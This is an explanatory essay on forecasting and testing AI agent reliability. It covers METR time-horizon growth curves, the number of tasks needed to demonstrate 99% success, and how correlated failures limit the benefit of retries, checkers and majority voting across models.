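A trend can fit past data well without predicting the future reliably. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. In these curves, model ability rises over time as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve that levels off. The straight line gives T50 a constant doubling time, while the quadratic makes the doubling time shrink. All four curves fit the data about equally well. The table gives Moss's mean dates for reaching two values of T50, with 95% intervals.

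| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three curves differ by ten months on the first date and two and a half years on the second. The S-curve almost never reaches either. Moss seems to count a month as about 730 hours, because GPT-5.2's T50 would reach a working month of 167 hours by about September 2027 if it doubled every 4.3 months.

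Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data barely changed the assumed range of dates, so they contain almost no information about whether such a date exists. The published intervals for all the curves are too narrow because Moss treated the human times as exact.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably best fit data going back to 2019. Moss then added the older models and found that the curves still fitted about equally well, although all of them fitted poorly around a bend in the trend that a single smooth curve can't reproduce. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust concerns the slope of the past trend, so it doesn't settle whether that slope will change.

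Some evidence suggests that the rate of progress has already changed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which is based on a benchmark index called AECI. METR thought that AI had probably driven much of the acceleration by helping with research, but had no decisive evidence. If better agents speed up the development of their successors, the repair process changes over time. None of the standard growth models includes that feedback.

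### Progress outside METR's tasks

A growth trend applies to the operational profile that produced it, and agents' real work may differ from METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. Naam found that 80%-success horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at a 3.6-month doubling time. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predicted.

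Part of the gap may arise because Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on another index, and because 80% horizons are sensitive to the shape of the success curve. But the internal data are closer to what a company deploying agents needs to know.

One of Naam's sources, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates for tasks of a fixed length. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The cumulative hazard, −ln(success rate), fell from 1.47 to 0.78, which implies that T50 doubled every 7.6 months if the hazard is constant, or every 4.6 months if κ = 0.6. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

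Progress also looks slower when reliability includes more than the success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, with five runs of each task. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

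Their overall reliability score averages three things:

- Consistency is how similar repeated runs are in outcome, actions and cost.
- Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when instructions, data formats or tools change.
- Predictability is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its results.

The score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose substantially. Models became better at estimating their overall chance of success and broke fewer rules, but their outcomes remained inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that gains in capability have produced only small gains in reliability.

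That conclusion depends on their definition, which deliberately separates reliability from accuracy. For a task with success rate p, they measure outcome consistency as (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, even though it fails far less often. This may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency.

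A reliability score can therefore rise slowly while the failure rate falls rapidly. A higher success rate helps users who can check each result and rerun the agent, but users who run it unattended also need to know which tasks it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one agent program for each, so the pattern may differ for other kinds of work.

The experiment provides most of the data a growth model would need. It tested several generations of models from each company repeatedly on the same tasks, with 12,375 ordinary runs on GAIA alone. An analyst could use these runs to estimate how the failure rate changed with each release. However, the data don't show what the developers changed between releases or how much training or testing each change took.

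## How much testing would a forecast of 99% reliability need?

METR notes that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are serious or hard to detect. The curves fitted to METR's data differ too much at 99% to show whether an agent is that reliable. Finding out requires running the agent on many tasks and counting the failures.

### A test with no failures

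Suppose an agent attempts n tasks drawn at random from the work it will do, and the results are independent. An agent with success rate p completes all n with probability p^n. If p is 99% or lower, the chance of a perfect score is at most 0.99^n. To keep that chance to 5% or less, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1,

which means 299 tasks. A perfect score then shows 99% reliability with 95% confidence, in the sense that an agent no better than 99% would get one at most one time in twenty. Showing 99.9% takes 2,995 tasks, and 99.9999% takes about three million. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, the number of tasks is always about three divided by the failure rate the tester wants to rule out.

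Good agents will often fail this test. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of a perfect score on 299 tasks. Allowing a few failures gives good agents a better chance of passing, but requires a longer test.

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed to show 99% | Chance that a 99.5% agent passes | Chance that a 99.9% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
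| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for 299 tasks, sees one failure and then continues to 473 would pass an agent that is 99% reliable 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Why repeated runs are not new tasks

If an agent solved all 228 tasks in METR's suite, the same calculation would give a success rate of at least 98.7% across a mixture of tasks, from one-second decisions to day-long projects. If it solved all 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the calculation would give a lower bound of only 90.8% for those longer tasks.

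METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. If each band covered one doubling of task length, covering one minute to 17 hours would take about 3,000 tasks, or 13 times the current suite. Timing one person on each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take at least 2,400 hours of successful work.

METR runs each task about six times, which gives nearly 1,400 results per agent. These can't replace results from 1,400 different tasks, because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Suppose an agent always fails 1% of tasks and always completes the rest. If it attempts 50 tasks six times each, it will succeed in all 300 runs unless the sample includes a task it can't do. The chance of a perfect score is therefore 0.99^50, or 61%, instead of the 5% it would be if all 300 runs were independent.

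Similar tasks cause a milder version of this problem. METR's suite has about 80 families of related tasks. If an agent always passed or failed a whole family together, a perfect score would count as only 80 independent results, enough to show a success rate of at least 96.3%.

Repeated runs measure an agent's reliability on one task. A company that wants the same kind of report every morning could test that job 299 times, as long as the report's data varied as much in the tests as it does in practice.

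### The limits engineers found for conventional software

Two papers from 1993 calculated how much testing the most demanding safety requirements would take. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

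Butler and Finelli also tested whether a growth model could reduce the testing time needed. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, reaching the required failure rate would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show how much more slowly reliability improves once programmers have removed the most frequent faults. In one command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about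 5,000 years of running.

A 99% success rate on an agent's tasks is a much easier target. Testers can run hundreds of agents in parallel, and each long task counts as one trial, whereas a flight computer processes ten inputs a second. Running time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. But if an agent must not delete the wrong database more than once in a million tasks, the three-million-task requirement applies, and a perfect record on METR's suite would provide almost no evidence that the agent is that reliable.

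By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that the main doubt then becomes whether the test environment and the program that scores the results are correct. They also denied that their earlier work had set a universal limit on what testing can show, saying that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They recommended stating every reliability claim together with the confidence it deserves.

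### What earlier evidence can add

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, which expresses what the tester believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior for a program's failure rate with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

R(t) = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

With no prior information, this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. Similarly, if every success rate for an agent is equally likely beforehand, then after n successes in a row, the probability that the next m tasks all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 299 successes, the next task has a 99.7% chance of succeeding, but the chance that the next 300 all succeed is only 50%.

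Prior evidence works like extra test results. If an earlier version's record counts as 200 successes and no failures, the new version needs only 98 more successes for a 95% probability that its success rate is above 99%. If the earlier record was 190 successes and 10 failures, and it was counted in full, the new version would need about 1,500 successes without a failure.

Nobody knows how much an old version's record should count when estimating a new version's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no accepted measure of similarity between two software products. Retraining can also make an agent worse. A tester who relies on a strong prior therefore needs good evidence for it, because a short test will do little to correct the prior if it is wrong.

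Even weak priors affect the conclusion when failures are rare. After 299 successes, a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely gives a 95% probability that the true rate is above 99%. Adding one imaginary failure to that prior lowers the probability to 80%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called HIP-LLM, which repeats the calculation for a range of priors and reports the highest and lowest results. The method also combines evidence from related kinds of task, so success at one kind of programming raises the estimate for another.

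Reporting a range is a sensible way to show how much the result depends on the prior, but there is little evidence that HIP-LLM is more accurate than simpler methods. In simulations with a known success rate, its errors were similar to those of the simpler methods when data were scarce. In two of the three simulations with more data, the medians reported for HIP-LLM fall outside its own 90% intervals, which is impossible if both calculations are correct.

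### Errors as large as the failure rate

A test of 99% reliability has to detect failures on one task in a hundred, so measurement errors of 1% can decide the result.

Errors in human times have a surprisingly large effect on T99. Barry's correction for METR treats each recorded time as the true time multiplied by random noise. The logarithm of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.78 for one person's time and 1.05 for an expert's guess. Averaging four people's times halves the first figure to 0.39. The correction extrapolates from copies of the data with extra noise, using the formula

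horizon with extra noise = observed horizon × exp(gλ),

where λ is the amount of extra noise as a multiple of the original variance and g is a fitted constant. Setting λ = −1 removes the original noise, at least in theory.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected T50 and T80 imply a steeper log-logistic curve. Extending that curve to 99% gives a T99 of 71 seconds, up from 19 seconds before the correction. Errors in the recorded times of tasks lasting minutes or hours can therefore change the estimated T99 almost fourfold, because they change the slope of the curve. The correction is very uncertain, so 71 seconds is not a reliable estimate either.

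Broken tasks affect the result more directly. If three of 299 tasks are impossible because of faulty instructions, even a perfect agent will fail the test. METR says the share of broken or wrongly scored tasks would have to be far below 1%. If the best possible score on a suite were 98%, every model's estimated T99 would be zero. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors.

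Scoring errors can also hide failures. An agent that succeeds 96% of the time will appear 99% reliable if the scoring program accepts three quarters of its wrong answers. Reviewing only the runs scored as failures makes this bias worse, because reviewers will correct runs that were wrongly failed but never find those that were wrongly passed.

Agents may also occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. If an agent fails 0.5% of tasks at random, those failures alone use up half of what a 99% target allows, and the agent has only a 22% chance of a perfect score on 299 trivial tasks. Some random failures come from the surrounding software. METR often has to restart runs because its testing infrastructure or the tasks break. Restarting is reasonable when measuring a model's ability, but a customer whose job crashes will count the crash as a failure.

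### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it has too few short tasks, and because broken tasks and choices of method would affect the result too much. It still expects the true horizons at higher reliability to follow a trend similar to those of T50 and T80. This is plausible if the success curve keeps its shape as agents improve, but knowing how fast T99 grows doesn't show how long it is today. Random failures could also keep horizons at very high reliability from following the trend. If agents fail 0.5% of tasks at random, T99 can keep growing along with T50, but T99.9 does not exist because agents can't reach 99.9% success on tasks of any length.

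### A different mix of tasks

A test result applies to the operational profile the test tasks came from, meaning the kinds of task and how often each occurs. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show how this works for language models. They define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated profile. The success rate for a profile is the weighted average

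p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where w₁ is the share of tasks of the first kind and p₁ is the success rate on them. They tested models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, a set of reading questions for high-school students. The table applies the formula to their scores.

| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | Overall, if 10% of tasks are RACE-H | Overall, if 90% are RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
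| GPT-4o | 91% | 55% | 87% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 84% | 89% | 85% |

A user with mostly BoolQ-like questions would find the two models about equally reliable, while one with mostly RACE-H questions would find GPT-4o far worse. GPT-4o's chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly is 26% for the first user and 0.5% for the second. However, the researchers describe GPT-4o as the second most reliable of four models on RACE-H, which does not fit a score of 55%. The example is therefore better evidence of how profiles affect reliability than of how reliable GPT-4o is.

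Agents' success rates can differ much more between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that the best agents of early 2025 had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning tasks. METR has also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

For some work, the time a person needs is a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long, and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Because accuracy falls so slowly with video length, extending the trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is not very informative about the model's abilities. METR recommends reporting a simple percentage in such cases. It also expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field,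 because developers can easily train models on tasks that are cheap to run and score.

A rare kind of task can decide whether an agent reaches 99% reliability. If 5% of an agent's tasks are of a kind it completes only 80% of the time, those failures alone use up the 1% that the target allows. A random sample can also miss a rare kind of task. If an agent always fails one kind that makes up one task in 300, and fails nothing else, it has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 299 tasks. Its 99.7% success rate meets the target with the current mix of tasks, but if that kind grows to one task in 20, the agent will fail 5% of the time.

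Testers who record results separately for each kind of task can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of tasks changes. This takes more data, because showing 99% reliability for each of ten kinds would require 2,990 successes. The recalculation also assumes that tasks within each kind stay the same.

### What a test plan should record

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest building a profile from records of real use. The tester collects the tasks users have given the system, sorts and counts them by kind, and updates each kind's share as new records arrive. Their method assumes that tasks are independent and that scoring is perfect. They advise against using it for agents unless each complete run counts as one trial, however many steps it takes.

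The table gives a plan for an imaginary company that wants an agent to handle refund requests.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent handles at least 99% of requests correctly, with 95% confidence |
| Agent | Exact model version, instructions, tools and permissions |
| Tasks | 628 different requests, drawn at random from the past three months |
| Mix | Number of requests and failures for each kind of refund |
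| Runs | One per request, with any repeats reported separately |
| Definition of failure | A wrong amount, an unauthorised action or no result, including crashes |
| Pass mark | At most two failures, chosen before the test |
| Prior evidence | None, or the earlier results used and the weight given to them |
| Scoring | Two people check every result, including those an automatic test accepts |
| Expiry | Repeat the test if the model, tools or mix of requests changes |

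The plan doesn't include how long the tasks take humans, because the company draws its tasks from its own work and doesn't need to estimate a time horizon. It would need those times only to predict success on jobs longer or shorter than the ones it tests.

Checking only some of the 628 results would leave too much doubt. If reviewers examined 200 accepted results and found no mistakes, up to 1.5% of the accepted results could still be wrong at 95% confidence, which is more than the failure rate the company wants to rule out.

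## Do retries, checks and voting stop failures from compounding?

The forecasts so far cover single runs. Users can also rerun an agent when a check fails, restart it from saved progress, or run several agents and take the majority answer. Engineers call this redundancy. The standard formulas for redundancy assume that failures are independent, but agents' failures usually aren't.

### Retries with a checker

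Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p, and a perfect checker rejects every failed attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of r attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^r.

If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success on every task, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 87.5%. Retries help less if some tasks are always beyond the agent. If the agent always completes a third of the tasks, never completes another third and completes the rest half the time, roughly as GPT-5 did near its T50, three attempts give (1 + 0 + 0.875)/3 = 62.5%. More attempts can't raise this above 67%.

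Real checkers also make mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result but also a share b of the wrong ones. Each attempt ends in rejection with probability d = (1 − p)(1 − b), so the chance of delivering a correct result within r independent attempts is

p × (1 − d^r)/(1 − d).

As r grows, this approaches p/(p + (1 − p)b). With p = 50% and b = 10%, it is 83% after three attempts and can't exceed 91%. The table applies the same checker to the three kinds of task above.

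| Attempts allowed | Correct result | Wrong result accepted | No result accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 3 | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Increasing the number of attempts from three to twenty raises the success rate by three points and the undetected failure rate by twenty points. On a task the agent can't do, each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong result to get past the checker.

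### Restarting one stage at a time

A checkpoint saves finished work so that a failure costs only the current stage. If a task has n independent stages, the agent completes each with probability q, and a perfect checker allows r attempts per stage, the whole task succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − q)^r]^n.

If an agent completes an eight-hour task half the time and its hazard rate is constant, it completes each one-hour stage with probability 0.5^(1/8) = 91.7%.

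| | Perfect checker | Checker accepts 10% of wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Three attempts at the whole task | 87.5% | 83% |
| Three attempts at each hour | 99.5% | 93% |

Checkpoints also reduce the agent's average work to the equivalent of about 8.7 hours, compared with 14 if it has to repeat the whole task.

With the imperfect checker, nearly all the remaining failures are errors it missed, and these still compound from stage to stage. If the same rates continued on longer tasks, the agent's T50 would be about 1,200 hours with the perfect checker and 74 hours with the imperfect one. Neither number is a credible forecast, because one stage the agent can never complete would stop the whole task. Restarting also helps little if the agent keeps the same faulty plan.

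### Majority voting

Voting needs no checker. If three agents are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, at least two are right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. But suppose the agents are always right on four fifths of tasks and each is right only half the time on the other fifth. Each agent is still right 90% of the time overall. On the hard fifth, the majority is also right only half the time, so the vote stays at 90% however many agents take part.

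Something also has to compare the answers, and it can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give the failure rate of the whole system as

v + (1 − v)F,

where v is the chance that the voting mechanism fails and F is the chance that a majority of the agents do. Adding agents can lower F but not v. With three independent agents at 90%, F is 2.8%, so a mechanism that fails 5% of the time gives a total failure rate of 7.7%. At 7.4%, it cancels the whole benefit of voting.

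### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program. Software engineers had hoped that the resulting versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

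Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. That is about ten times the roughly 126 inputs expected if the programs failed independently.

Programs from both universities had the shared mistakes, so the mistakes did not come from copying or a common teacher. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

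Proponents of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original claim covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson said that separate versions might still help, but less than the independence formula predicts.

### Why separately written programs fail together

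A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had published a model that explains this result. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

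The first term is the probability that both would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In the coin-toss example, the average difficulty is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04, so two agents fail together on 5% of tasks instead of 1%. Their failures are correlated even though the agents, like the programmers, never influence each other. This is the same effect as frailty, except that difficulty varies across inputs instead of tasks.

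One calculates the failure rate of a majority vote among N versions by applying the independent formula to each input separately, then averaging the results. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case in which the average version fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs would take 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently.

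Adding versions can also make things worse, because a larger vote is more likely to get an input wrong when most versions fail on it. In another of their examples, seven versions did better than any larger number.

One way out is to make the versions differ on purpose. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe a later model in which two teams use different methods, A and B. The variance then becomes a covariance:

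P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, their failure probabilities have negative covariance, and both fail less often than if their failures were independent. For agents, the obvious way to try this is to use different models.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by coding agents. They used five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest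 circle that contains them.

Voting in threes still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, but mostly by protecting against one bad program that caused more than half of all the failures. The other programs averaged about 173 failures. The worst trios failed 419 times, presumably because two of their members shared the circle mistake.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting with twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt or the programming language made much less difference than changing the model.

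In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), one agent handed its work to another over 18,000 trials. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent made shared failures less common, but choosing one from a different company didn't reduce them further. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that an agent that reviews another's work is very often the same model with a different prompt. Such a checker is likely to miss the errors the first agent makes, so its b would be highest for those errors.

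Correlated failures make a backup agent less useful, because it tends to fail when the main agent does. But they make a chain of agents that must all succeed more likely to succeed, because the same number of failures is concentrated in fewer runs, which leaves more runs with no failures.

Studies of question answering find the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the gap shows that a checker good at picking out correct answers could score well above a majority vote.

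*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that one model's repeated answers to rough numerical estimation questions scattered almost independently around that model's average answer. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging more runs therefore reduces the scatter but not the bias that the models share. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found lower correlations, from 0.38 to 0.65, between five models' results on 500 practical calculations.

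It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Both findings could be right, because the first study counted programs that failed the same tests and the second counted identical wrong answers.

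Voting with a weak model can also be worse than using the best model alone. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read safety warnings from web pages about nine chemicals, ten times each. The best model never failed, the middle one failed in 7 of 87 runs and the weakest in 30 of 90. The majority vote of the three failed once in 90. With only nine chemicals, this can't show that the best model is better than the vote, but it gives no reason to pay for three models.

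### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success for voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models working alone failed almost every time beyond five or six disks.

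Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Each call received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same answer, the correct answer wins with probability

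1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and the chance of completing s steps is this number to the power s. With a 1% error rate per call, a million-step task has essentially no chance at k = 2, a 34% chance at k = 3 and a 99% chance at k = 4. That last level of reliability costs only about four calls per step. The k needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times as long needs only a few more votes per step.

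GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was low enough for k = 3, and the system made every move correctly.

Voting needs small steps because two long answers agree only if every move matches. The cost therefore rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. At 99% accuracy per move, making 100 moves per call would cost about 2.7 times as much as making one, and making 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much.

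Errors were not fully independent even here. On some positions the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance predicts, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding badly formatted or unusually long answers removed some of these shared errors. A single step on which the model is usually wrong would have ruined the run. If calls were right only 40% of the time on one step, voting with k = 3 would choose the wrong move 77% of the time.

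### Which tasks can be split and checked

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, a few lines of text describe the whole position, and answers can be compared exactly. A short conventional program could also solve it. The experiment therefore shows that voting can make agents extremely reliable at executing a known procedure, but it provides little evidence about whether they can find the procedure themselves. Meyerson and colleagues have also tried letting agents vote on how to divide a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

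Tasks that resemble the puzzle include converting records from one format to another, extracting facts from thousands of documents, and translating a program piece by piece when each piece has good tests. In each case, someone can say in advance what a finished piece looks like, and the next piece needs only a short summary of the earlier work.

Other tasks are hard to split for different reasons. Two good research plans may have nothing in common, so there is no majority to count, and a model used in the vote to judge which plans are equivalent can also make mistakes. In debugging, the next step may not be known until the last one is finished. A retry can't reverse a payment or restore a deleted database, so any check or vote has to come before the action.

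Redundancy is also less useful for extending time horizons than the million-step result suggests, because METR doesn't count a batch of short problems as a long task. The puzzle's moves must be made in order, but each takes a person only seconds once the position is known. METR's tasks of eight hours or more are long partly because nobody has divided them into such short steps.
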